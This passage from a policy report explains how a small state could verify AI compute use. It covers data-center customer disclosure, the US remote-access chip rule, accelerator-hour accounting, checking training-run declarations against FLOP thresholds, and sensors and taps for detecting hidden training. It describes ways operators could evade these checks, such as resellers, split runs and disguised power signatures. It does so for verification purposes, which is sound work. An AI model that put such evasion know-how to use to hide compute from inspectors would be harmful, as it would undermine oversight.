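Malaysian regulations don't require data centers to disclose their end users, according to Teoh. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. Officials have no compulsory disclosures to check this estimate against, though it may well be right. They also can't convert it from electrical capacity into a number of accelerators unless they know how much of the capacity runs ordinary websites and storage.

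Private companies hold some of the missing information. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to supply some details about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. It may therefore know more about the customers of some Malaysian data centers than the ministry that regulates those centers. But partners can apply the cap only if they recognize which customers are Chinese, and the company with three Malaysian directors was designed to make that difficult.

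### The American rule of November 2026

For years, American law also let data centers rent chips to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a license, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014.

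The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that it filed on November 16, 2026, and that took effect three days later. Under the rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns or controls them. The text mostly uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order replaced the term.

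"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the measure that also appears in Malaysia's permit rules. An H100 has 15,824 units.

> 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

That is about 95 servers. The example site has nearly 11 times as many accelerators, and the 300 servers in the hard-drive case would have been about three times the threshold if each had eight H100s.

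According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data center operator in a host country can't avoid the rule's threshold by spreading work over several buildings that share resources, because the rule adds them together. The rule also covers changes after the chips arrive, so an operator that exports nothing can still need a license after signing a new customer. The law firm suggests that companies comment on the threshold and how totals are counted toward it, and the public comment period runs until January 19, 2027. Until the counting method is clearer, an official should keep totals for each customer and for all customers from these countries combined.

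Data centers that were already serving such companies above the threshold need a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to continue. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule makes contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements, so an operator that relied on the 2009 opinion can't be sure its past contracts were legal.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products in an online shop. This exemption could be hard to check because a bare-metal operator's records would look the same for a recommender and a training run.

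A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports certain information. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

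The main benefit for a national authority is that operators will now have to collect files on who owns their customers. The authority will still need its own legal right to read those files. The files may also contain little about a customer whose parent company is clearly in, say, Norway, because the rule is meant to keep computing power from particular countries. An agreement that limited training runs everywhere would require the same information about every customer.

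### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a broader fix, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau use licenses and penalties to regulate remote access to the hardware as well as its export. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). At the end of July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress.

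It is unclear whether the annual defense bill will include the Act. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) named three chip bills that senators expected to include, and the Act was not one of them. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a slate of chip measures for the final package, but *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) doesn't list them. An official drafting rules in another country should treat the Act as a proposal and the November rule as the law in force.

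The House and Senate texts also differ. IAPS reads the House version as covering software as a service, which could give the bureau power over access to American AI models as well as chips. The Senate version covers only infrastructure. IAPS recommends adding platforms, but warns that too broad a definition would give the executive branch sweeping authority over ordinary software. If reports that Chinese users could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s are right, IAPS says, that would increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent.

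### Where the example site's hours went

An accelerator-hour is one accelerator available for one hour. The official starts with all the hours that the site could have supplied in a 30-day month:

> 8,192 accelerators × 24 hours × 30 days = 5,898,240 accelerator-hours

The operator's bills cover 5.0 million of them.

| Customer | Arrangement | Servers | Accelerator-hours billed |
|---|---|---|---|
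| Tenant A | Bare metal, reserved all month | 512 | 2,949,120 |
| Tenant B | Bare metal, reserved all month | 192 | 1,105,920 |
| Foreign reseller | Virtual machines, reserved all month | 128 | 737,280 |
| Small tenants | Managed service, billed by the hour | Varies | 207,680 |
| **Total** | | | **5,000,000** |

The official should check what the bills measure before subtracting anything. Some operators bill by the server-hour, which the official has to multiply by eight. A reserved server costs the same whether or not the tenant uses it, so Tenant A's 2.9 million hours are the most it could have used. Checking whether those hours fit a training run that Tenant A declares takes a separate calculation. The reseller's invoices to its own customers cover hours that the operator has already billed to the reseller, so adding them would count the same hours twice.

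This leaves 898,240 hours, equal to about 156 servers running all month. The three large customers have 832 servers between them. The operator keeps the other 192 as a pool for small tenants, spares and its own work, so the missing hours should be in that pool.

**Failures.** The operator's repair tickets show that an average of 20 servers were out of service, which accounts for 115,200 accelerator-hours. The official can check whether this is plausible against Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 419 unexpected interruptions, most of them from hardware faults, in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, half as many accelerators would have about 116 interruptions in 30 days. Each would have to put an eight-accelerator server out of service for about five days to account for the lost hours, which is believable if spare parts come from abroad. If the operator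 had blamed failures for 500,000 hours, each repair would have had to take more than three weeks, and the official should have asked for the manufacturer's warranty records.

Operators test new machines and sometimes run their own software on them. Here the logs show 16 servers running under staff accounts, or 92,160 hours. The official should ask for the list of jobs, because the operator could be training a model for a sister company and calling it "internal testing."

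**Idle time.** The scheduler shows no jobs on an average of 75 servers, or 432,000 hours. Anyone can delete a job from a log, so the official compares the log with the power readings for each rack. Servers training hard draw about 7.8 kW each, so 75 of them would draw nearly 600 kW. Idle ones draw far less. The readings for these 75 servers are low throughout the month, which supports the operator's account.

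**Unlisted customers.** After these deductions, 258,880 hours remain. The power readings show another 40 servers that were busy all month but appear on no bill. According to the network records, they are in the reseller's partition. The operator says it gave the reseller a free trial. Even at $2 an hour, the trial would be worth about $460,000, so the official asks for the signed trial agreement and gets it.

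| Use | Average servers | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Out of service | 20 | 115,200 |
| Operator's own use | 16 | 92,160 |
| Idle | 75 | 432,000 |
| Reseller's free trial | 40 | 230,400 |
| Unexplained | 5 | 28,480 |
| **Total not billed** | **156** | **898,240** |

The unexplained hours are only 0.5 percent of the site's total. Most could be short gaps between jobs, when the platform is wiping one customer's data and preparing the machine for the next. The official should still check how they are distributed, since a few minutes scattered across every server would fit that explanation better than six hours every night on the same servers. The unexplained hours equal about 40 accelerators running all month, more than twice the 16-accelerator threshold in the 2025 draft agreement, so even an accounting this accurate couldn't rule out a small forbidden cluster.

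The reseller is the bigger problem. Including the free trial, it had 168 servers with 1,344 accelerators, for a total of 967,680 accelerator-hours, or about 16 percent of the site's capacity. That many accelerators is well above the American threshold if enough of the reseller's customers have Chinese parent companies. But the reseller keeps its customer list at its head office in another country, so the operator doesn't know who the customers are.

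The authority can't compel a foreign reseller to disclose its records, but it can regulate operators. It could forbid them to sell large blocks to a reseller unless the contract requires the reseller to identify its customers and keep a copy of its logs in the host country. It could also ask the reseller's home government for help, which may take months and depends on that government's goodwill. Until one of these works, the report should list the 967,680 hours as "reseller known, end users unknown", because listing them under the reseller's name alone would make the accounts look complete.

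### Confidentiality and disclosure

Tenants have good reasons to object to disclosing this information. A competitor who learns how many accelerators a company rents, and when, can infer that it is preparing a new product. A bank or a hospital may have promised its own customers not to reveal where it processes their data. Job logs contain employees' names. And if one country asks for far more information than its neighbors do, some tenants will move to those neighbors, and the finance minister will notice the lost business sooner than anyone notices an undeclared training run.

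Operators may also have a commercial reason to identify their customers. After the Megaspeed affair, banks paused about half of the financing deals for planned data centers in Malaysia, according to the banking executives whom Teoh interviewed. One of them said that no lender would deal with a company once the US had opened an investigation into it. An operator that can show who its customers are should find it easier to borrow money and buy chips, though this won't persuade a tenant who wants to stay hidden.

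The authority can reduce the harm by asking only for the names, dates, quantities and owners it needs. The law should forbid officials from collecting training data, model files or the questions that people type into a chatbot, because the authority doesn't need them. Officials can read detailed job logs at the operator's office and take away only totals, with penalties for leaks.

The authority needs a common identifier for each customer, such as a company registration number, even if it publishes only national totals. If each operator instead replaces customers' names with its own code numbers, nobody can tell that customer 17 at one site is customer 4 at another, and a company could stay below any threshold by renting a little from each operator.

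The authority also has to decide which tenants are large enough to name. At the draft agreement's threshold of 16 H100s, the files of minor tenants would take up most of a small office's time. The American threshold of about 758 H100s would avoid that but leave out a tenant with 700. A workable compromise might be to require operators to keep records on every tenant, report the larger ones by name and the rest as a total, and let officials see any individual file when the totals don't add up.

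### The background the task needs

The authority needs someone who has run a cloud platform or a university computing cluster and knows what a scheduler log should look like and which records a system keeps by default. This person should be able to query a database, because a month of logs from a busy managed service can run to millions of lines. An auditor from a telephone company would also find the work familiar, since telephone companies similarly reconcile minutes used with minutes billed.

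Tracing ownership suits bank compliance officers and financial-crime investigators better than engineers, because they already trace shell companies. Even a small country with a banking sector will have some. They can learn what an accelerator is in an afternoon, whereas an engineer would need much longer to learn how a nominee director works. The authority also needs a lawyer, probably part-time, to check contracts for clauses on subletting and access to logs, and to draft requests to foreign governments.

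## Checking a declaration about a training run

The authority now knows which tenants had which machines at the example site, and for how long. Those hours limit how much computation a tenant could have done, but they don't show what it was for. If a tenant declares a training run, an official can estimate its size in two ways, from the model and its data and from the accelerators and the time they ran. A large gap between the estimates means that a record is wrong or that the machines did something the tenant hasn't declared.

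### What a useful declaration contains

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers notify the regulator between a few days and two weeks before a large run starts. By then a developer has fixed the design, reserved the hardware and finished its smaller experiments, so it can estimate the run's total compute well. Figures given months earlier would be guesses, and notification after the run would be too late for the regulator to prevent anything.

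A small authority could fit the necessary information on one page and ask for estimates before the run and actual figures afterward. The tokens in the third row are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads.

| Entry | Example | What the official does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 70 billion | Compares it with the size of the saved model |
| Active parameters | 70 billion | Uses it in the first estimate |
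| Training tokens | 15 trillion, counting repeats | Uses it in the first estimate |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit | Looks up the chip's peak speed |
| Hardware | 8,192 H100s | Compares it with the inventory and the tenant's contract |
| Dates of each stage | 22.5 days of main training | Compares them with job logs and power readings |
| Utilization | 40 percent | Recalculates it from the training log |
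| Later training stages | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Adds their computation to the total |
| Other work | Synthetic data, tests, abandoned runs | Explains hours that the training doesn't |

The official can quickly check the first row against the size of the saved model file. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. If the file is 280 gigabytes, the official should ask whether the developer stored the model at a higher precision or trained a larger one.

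The 2025 draft agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would require far more. The state would have to report every run above a certain size before it begins and give the inspectorate supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. They couldn't take any data away, so the host country would mainly have to provide a secure place for them to read it.

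### Two ways to estimate the computation

The first estimate needs only two numbers from the declaration:

> Training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

To process one token, the model performs two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula ignores some work that grows with the length of the text, but this rarely matters. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a detailed calculation that gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent.

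The second estimate uses the hardware:

> Training compute in FLOP = accelerators × peak speed in FLOP per second × utilization × time in seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at 20 to 60 percent for language models. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. The peak speed depends on the numerical precision. Chips typically work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an official who looks up the speed for the wrong precision will be off by a factor of two.

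Estimates made in good faith can differ by up to a factor of two when the official has to guess some of the inputs. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. If the difference is between two and ten, the official should ask questions but doesn't have grounds to accuse anyone.

Even with accurate inputs, an official can easily miscalculate the computation used in a training run by counting each token only once. One model in the EU's official examples was trained on a dataset of 61 billion tokens but went through it 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. Using the size of the dataset would underestimate the computation by a factor of 164.

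Another of the EU's examples shows why it helps to calculate both ways. A model with 1 billion parameters used 370,000 hours of H100 time, which at 50 percent utilization comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The EU's example uses only this hardware formula. By the first formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach the same total, three times as many as any other model on the list. The true utilization may have been much lower, or the hours may include work other than ordinary training.

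### How the EU tells developers to count

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP falls into a stricter category unless its developer can show that it poses no systemic risk. The developer has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the total. Under the annex, developers may use either formula if they document their assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, without breaking the estimation rules.

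| Counts toward the total | Doesn't need to count |
|---|---|
| All training that changes the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Tests and safety evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that anyone can download |
| Training the models that the developer merged into the final one | Training a "parent" model whose output the new model learns from |
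| | Training separate models that score the new model's answers |
| | Experiments that only taught the staff something |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Work from the right-hand column can keep accelerators busy for weeks, so an honest developer's hardware records may well show more computation than its declaration. A treaty might classify some work differently. The draft agreement, for instance, treats a large search for good training settings as a training run if the search updates a model's parameters.

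The two sets of rules also treat numerical precision differently. The EU counts every operation equally, whether it uses 8 bits or 32. The draft counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a 32-bit training run would have a higher count under the draft than under the EU rules. A declaration form should state which rules apply, or developers will use the ones they know.

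### How fast the example site reaches the thresholds

At 40 percent utilization, the whole site produces:

> 8,192 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP a day

| Threshold | What happens above it | Time at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (draft agreement) | The run needs a report and approval in advance | 51 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP (draft agreement) | Further training of a finished model is banned | 8.6 hours |
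| 10^24 FLOP (draft agreement) | Any training run is banned | 3.6 days |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | The stricter duties apply | 36 days |

The limit of 10^23 covers training after the main stage and any training of models that existed before the agreement. The earlier estimate of a day and a half for 10^24 was based on the assumption, taken from Scher and colleagues' commentary, that chips run at full speed. That assumption is sensible for setting limits, but an official who used it to check a declaration would overestimate the compute used in nearly every run.

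### The example site: 60 days of full load

Suppose the current contracts end and one developer rents all 8,192 accelerators. The developer declares a model with 70 billion parameters, all active, trained on 15 trillion tokens.

> 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
>
> 6.3 × 10^24 ÷ 2.8 × 10^23 a day = 22.5 days

This is below the EU threshold but more than six times the draft agreement's ceiling, so under the draft the authority would have had to stop the run before it began. Suppose that only the EU threshold applies. The logs show the site at full load for 60 days:

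> 60 days × 2.8 × 10^23 = 1.68 × 10^25 FLOP
>
> 1.68 × 10^25 − 6.3 × 10^24 ≈ 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained

The hardware estimate is about 2.7 times the declared total. That is more than the usual disagreement between the methods but far less than a factor of ten. The gap depends heavily on the utilization figure, which so far is only the developer's claim.

| Utilization | Computation in 60 days | Unexplained |
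|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 6.3 × 10^24 | None |
| 20 percent | 8.4 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| 40 percent | 1.68 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| 60 percent | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

The official should therefore ask first for the training log, which normally records how many tokens the system processed each second. At 40 percent utilization, this run would process about 7.7 million tokens per second. If the log shows 2.9 million, the 15 trillion tokens did take 60 days, and utilization was only 15 percent. That would be unusually low, but a badly configured network could cause it. Monitoring programs often report "full load" whenever a chip is busy, even if it is running slowly.

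If the log does show 7.7 million tokens a second, the official can work through the other innocent explanations.

| Possible explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| The model went through its data more than once | The number of training steps and tokens per step |
| The developer abandoned an earlier run | That run's log and saved copies of the model |
| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning followed | Separate job records for each stage |
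| The machines generated synthetic data | The generated files, including the rejected ones, or a log of their size |
| The machines answered users' questions | Traffic and billing records for the service |
| The software repeated calculations to save memory | The setting in the training code |

Some of these effects are too small to account for the gap. Repeating the forward calculation for every token adds at most two operations to the usual six, so it could turn 22.5 days into 30 but not into 60. Hardware failures explain even less. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures during the training of Llama 3 reduced utilization by only about 1 percent.

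An honest explanation can also create a legal problem. If the model went through its data 2.7 times, it processed 40 trillion tokens, which accounts for all 60 days. But the run then used 1.68 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold, so the declaration is wrong.

The same arithmetic works for a tenant that uses part of a site. Tenant A reserved 512 servers for a 30-day month, or about 2.9 million accelerator-hours. To train this 70-billion-parameter model in that month, it would have needed a utilization of 60 percent, the top of the normal range. If Tenant A declared that it had done so, the official should ask whether part of the training took place elsewhere.

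### Where the arithmetic fails

**Mixture-of-experts models** have many groups of parameters and use only a few of them for each token. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. An official who used the total parameter count would get 3.6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the developer had passed the EU threshold. The official can't work out the active number from the file size, so they need the model's configuration file and someone who can read it.

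Such models also need less hardware than their size suggests. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 accelerators, according to Erben and colleagues, while the example site has four times as many. Scher and colleagues estimate that the training run used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Writing the answers can take more computation than learning from them, but a token count may cover only the answers used for learning. Erben and colleagues say they have limited insight into how developers train reasoning models this way. They note that DeepSeek, the only major developer to disclose much about it, spent a significant part of its computation on this stage. An official can still count the accelerator-hours, so the hardware estimate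 is better here than one based on tokens.

**Synthetic data.** Developers often use one model to write training text for another and discard most of the output. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps one in ten, generating the text takes about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. Training a model of the same size on the remaining trillion tokens takes only 4.2 × 10^23. Under the EU's rules, the compute used to generate the text counts only if the developer keeps the data private. Erben and colleagues would leave it out either way, because the data can be reused for other models and nobody can reliably tell from a dataset which model wrote it. The official may therefore find weeks of heavy chip use that are legal but can't be calculated from the finished model.

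**Inference that resembles training.** Generating synthetic data, writing answers for reinforcement learning and serving customers all involve running a model without changing it. The hardware may look much the same in each case, but the rules treat the three differently. A job label such as "inference" doesn't show which of the three a job was, so the official needs to know where the output went.

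A developer may split a training run across sites or countries. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train across several data centers with little loss of efficiency. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), reinforcement learning makes this easier because the sites need to exchange updates less often. If sites like the example in three countries each contribute a day and a half, each national authority will count 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is about 1.3 × 10^24, which is over the draft's ceiling. The first formula covers the whole run wherever it took place, but only if the developer declares the whole model. Each run needs an identifier that all the authorities use, and someone, presumably the international inspectorate, has to add up their figures.

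### Whether thresholds still track capability

All this work assumes that the amount of computation used to train a model indicates what it can do, which is still true to some extent. Erben and colleagues plot 231 language models and show that larger training runs clearly produced better predictions of text. But they find that the connection between training computation and ability has weakened, because developers now gain much of a model's ability after the main training stage or by letting it compute longer before it answers.

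The computation needed for a given ability may also be falling much faster than the factor of three a year cited in the draft agreement's commentary. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. At a factor of 60, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take only 1.7 × 10^23 in a year. A threshold that seems cautious now could therefore be too high by a large but unpredictable amount in a year or two.

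Developers can also build on existing models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training computation, and that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, can produce comparable abilities with much less computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold rules and finds that none of them attaches any duty to inference. In its example, an ability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, but developers already use this trade-off. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes counting inference as well as training, which would be hard to administer because a model's users may be spread over many data centers.

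Whether a compute threshold is still useful depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues would use the EU's threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, so it could rise over the years. They can accept that smaller models catch up with last year's best, because the AI Act lets regulators designate a model on other grounds too. Scher and colleagues want a treaty to prevent a dangerous ability from appearing at all, so its threshold would have to fall as methods improve. They would rather limit abilities directly, but they settle for limiting computation because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

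A small authority won't set the compute threshold, but it can keep the original entries of every declaration instead of only the total. If the threshold drops from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, a clerk can then recalculate the old declarations in an afternoon.

### Six layers of stronger checks

The two formulas can reveal a careless declaration, but a developer that falsifies its logs, token counts and job records consistently will pass. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of evidence that could catch such a developer. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, but a state would want several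 in case one failed.

The layers that rely on people are closest to ready. The technical ones can probably be evaded until engineers solve many research problems. The scheme covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so it may not catch a cluster near the draft agreement's 16-chip limit.

### Compute accounting

By assigning the example site's accelerator-hours to known uses, the authority has already done most of what researchers call compute accounting. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator must then show that too few hours are left over for a forbidden run. An official can convert the leftover hours into FLOP:

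> Possible hidden training = unverified accelerator-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

One H100 at 40 percent utilization performs 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. In the month the authority examined, several tenants shared the example site, and two items remained unresolved.

| Open item | Accelerator-hours | At 40 percent | At 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained hours | 28,480 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 6.1 × 10^22 |
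| The reseller's unknown customers | 967,680 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 |

The official should use the 60 percent column because the aim is to find the most computation someone could have hidden. The unexplained hours are too few for a banned run, meaning one above the draft's ceiling of 10^24, but they would be enough for a run that needs approval. If the same number of hours went unexplained every month, they could add up to a banned run in under a year and a half. The reseller's hours are enough for a banned run in a single month.

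Inspectors can't learn about machines elsewhere by accounting for those at a known site. The 24 servers they couldn't find contain 192 accelerators, which together could exceed 10^24 FLOP in about five months at 40 percent utilization.

A small authority can do this accounting today when a company makes the declaration. To check a declaration from a government that controls the logs and the meters, the authority would need trusted sensors and a way to confirm that the declared jobs took place.

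### Re-running samples

An inspector can confirm a declared job by repeating part of it. *SciCheck* (2026) describes one procedure:

1. The developer divides the run into short segments and saves a copy of the model at the end of each.
2. It calculates a hash of every copy, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the copy does. It combines the hashes into one and records the result where it can't alter it later.
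3. A random draw selects the segments to check. It takes place only after the developer has recorded the hash, so the developer can't prepare just those segments.
4. The verifier loads the model from the start of each selected segment, repeats the training on the same data, and compares the result with the saved copy.

The sample can be small. If 1 percent of the segments are false, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, according to a formula used in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. This holds whatever the size of the run. Suppose the developer divides the 70-billion-parameter run into 100,000 segments. Repeating 300 of them takes about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3 percent of the original run's compute, and eight H100 servers could do it in about nine days.

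Storage is a bigger obstacle. Each copy needs at least 140 gigabytes, so 100,000 copies would fill at least 14 million gigabytes. After each full pass through the data, *SciCheck* lets the developer delete the copies that weren't selected. But large language models may go through most of their data only once, so their developers would have to record hashes and draw samples more often.

The repeated result may also differ slightly from the original because computers round numbers, and the order in which thousands of chips add them up affects the rounding. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as difficult in training systems built for speed and notes that the techniques for achieving it can raise costs. Cankaya argues that it is possible if the operator records the chip type, the exact model, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests were processed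 together. However, Cankaya's demonstration used a 4-billion-parameter model answering questions, so it doesn't establish whether exact repetition is possible when training a large model. In the meantime, the two sides would need to agree on how much difference to tolerate.

A developer won't hand its model and data to a foreign inspector, so the repetition has to happen somewhere both sides trust. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both sides have verified. Cankaya would instead put a small, isolated facility, perhaps only three racks, inside the data center under inspection. It would contain at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and would release a result only if all the systems agreed. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and nobody has built either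 kind of facility.

### Network measurement

Cankaya's design, described in a 2026 working draft, also includes a way for inspectors to check that the operator has declared every job. Devices called network taps would copy the traffic going in and out of a group of servers and calculate its hashes. The verifier would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the traffic. Later, the verifier could pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to bring the matching traffic to the isolated facility and show which declared job had produced it.

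*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes the tap in more detail, with processors from both sides checking each other's hashes. It does not cover undeclared data centers or which jobs an agreement should allow.

Cankaya believes that checking only a run's total FLOP would be too coarse to stop covert development, and so wants evidence that identifies every calculation a model makes. This is much more ambitious than a FLOP threshold requires. The parts for the tap that would collect this evidence could in principle be bought off the shelf, and Cankaya aims to keep its cost below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1 percent. But no one has yet built the complete tap, and training is harder to monitor than inference because the chips exchange much more data.

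A simpler measure uses the same difference between training and inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. Answers to users are short texts that fit through a slow connection. Training normally exchanges updates every few seconds, and a full set of updates for a 70-billion-parameter model is about 140 gigabytes, which would take nearly 19 minutes to send at one gigabit a second. Better compression would shorten this time, so the limit would need regular review. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would probably be enough. An inspector would mainly have to check cables and switch settings, which makes this one of the more practical options for a small country.

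### Workload classification

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a chip is doing without reading its data. Newer experimental results for power readings are more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart's 2024 assessment. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil around the supply cable to measure the current flowing to a GPU for 23.4 hours. Software learned what permitted work looked like, then raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 episodes in which training was mixed in with declared inference, usually within about three seconds.

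It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of the example site's 8,192 accelerators had a sensor that performed equally well, the authority would receive more than 900 false alarms an hour. The software first learns what normal work looks like from a recording. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the software can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault, so someone independent has to supervise the recording.

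Kimpson and colleagues' detector looks for training in the power use of a whole building. They tested it against eight ways of disguising the training. Only one worked, and it hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87 percent of those runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computation for the same result. A pilot in a real building with several tenants would be a useful next step after these simulations, and a small country could offer one.

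### What a small authority can do itself

| Check | How ready it is | Role of a small authority |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the two estimates | Usable now | Do it alone |
| Compute accounting | Usable now for companies, not for a dishonest government | Do it alone and share the results |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now, with uncertain results | Do it alone, with an international channel as well |
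| Slow connections between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | Host it and inspect the cables |
| Workload classification | Tested in small experiments and simulations | Host the sensors and supervise their installation |
| Re-running samples | Procedures exist, but no trusted facility | Host the facility and secure the records |
| Network taps | Design stage | Host them |
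| Security features in chips | Some exist, but rival states can't yet rely on them | Leave it to chipmakers and the inspectorate |
| Foreign intelligence | In use now | Leave it to larger states |

Hosting equipment takes work even when foreigners supply it, because someone has to guard it, record who touches it and be present whenever a technician opens the cabinet. A country trusted by both sides of an agreement might attract a shared facility, but it would then have to protect some of the most valuable files in the industry.

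Whistleblowers are harder to keep anonymous in a small country. If 40 people work at the only large data center, the manager can probably guess who made a report. Employees should therefore be able to report directly to the international inspectorate, and the law should protect them if their names come out. Interviews are easier to arrange than a whistleblower program. An official can ask three engineers separately how long the main run took and what the machines were used for afterward, then compare their answers with the declaration.

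To do the calculations and discuss them, the authority needs at least one person who has trained a model on a few hundred accelerators. Such a person will know that a drop in tokens per second at 3 a.m. is probably a failed server, and that five weeks with no reported work after a run are suspicious if the power meter shows a full load. A scientist who has run weather or physics simulations on a supercomputer would already know much of this and could learn the rest from a cooperative developer's logs.

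## How many specialists the work takes and how scarce they are

The four checks at the example site require six kinds of expertise, and few people have more than two of them. For example, an electrical engineer may never have seen a training log, and someone who has trained large models has probably never read a customs entry. A small state needs to know how many days of each kind of work to expect before it decides whom to hire and whom to borrow.

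### Six roles

| Role | Routine work | Judgment that needs experience | Nearest profession in a small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power or mechanical engineer | Compares meters, bills and cooling logs with the declared servers | Spotting a circuit that no meter covers | Energy auditor, or engineer at a utility or hospital |
| Customs analyst | Collects entries and packing lists, keeps the ledger | Recognizing AI servers in an entry for "computer parts" | Customs classification officer or broker |
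| Hardware inspector | Scans labels, opens sampled servers, checks seals | Judging an operator's explanation for a missing machine | Stock auditor, paired with a data center technician |
| Cloud systems engineer | Matches servers, bills and job logs to customers | Noticing that two tenants are really one, or that a log has gaps | Administrator of a university computing cluster |
| Machine-learning engineer | Recalculates declared training runs | Telling a badly run training job from a hidden one | Scientist who runs simulations on a supercomputer |
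| Legal case officer | Sends requests, traces owners, tracks deadlines | Knowing when the evidence justifies an accusation | Bank compliance officer, or lawyer at a regulator |

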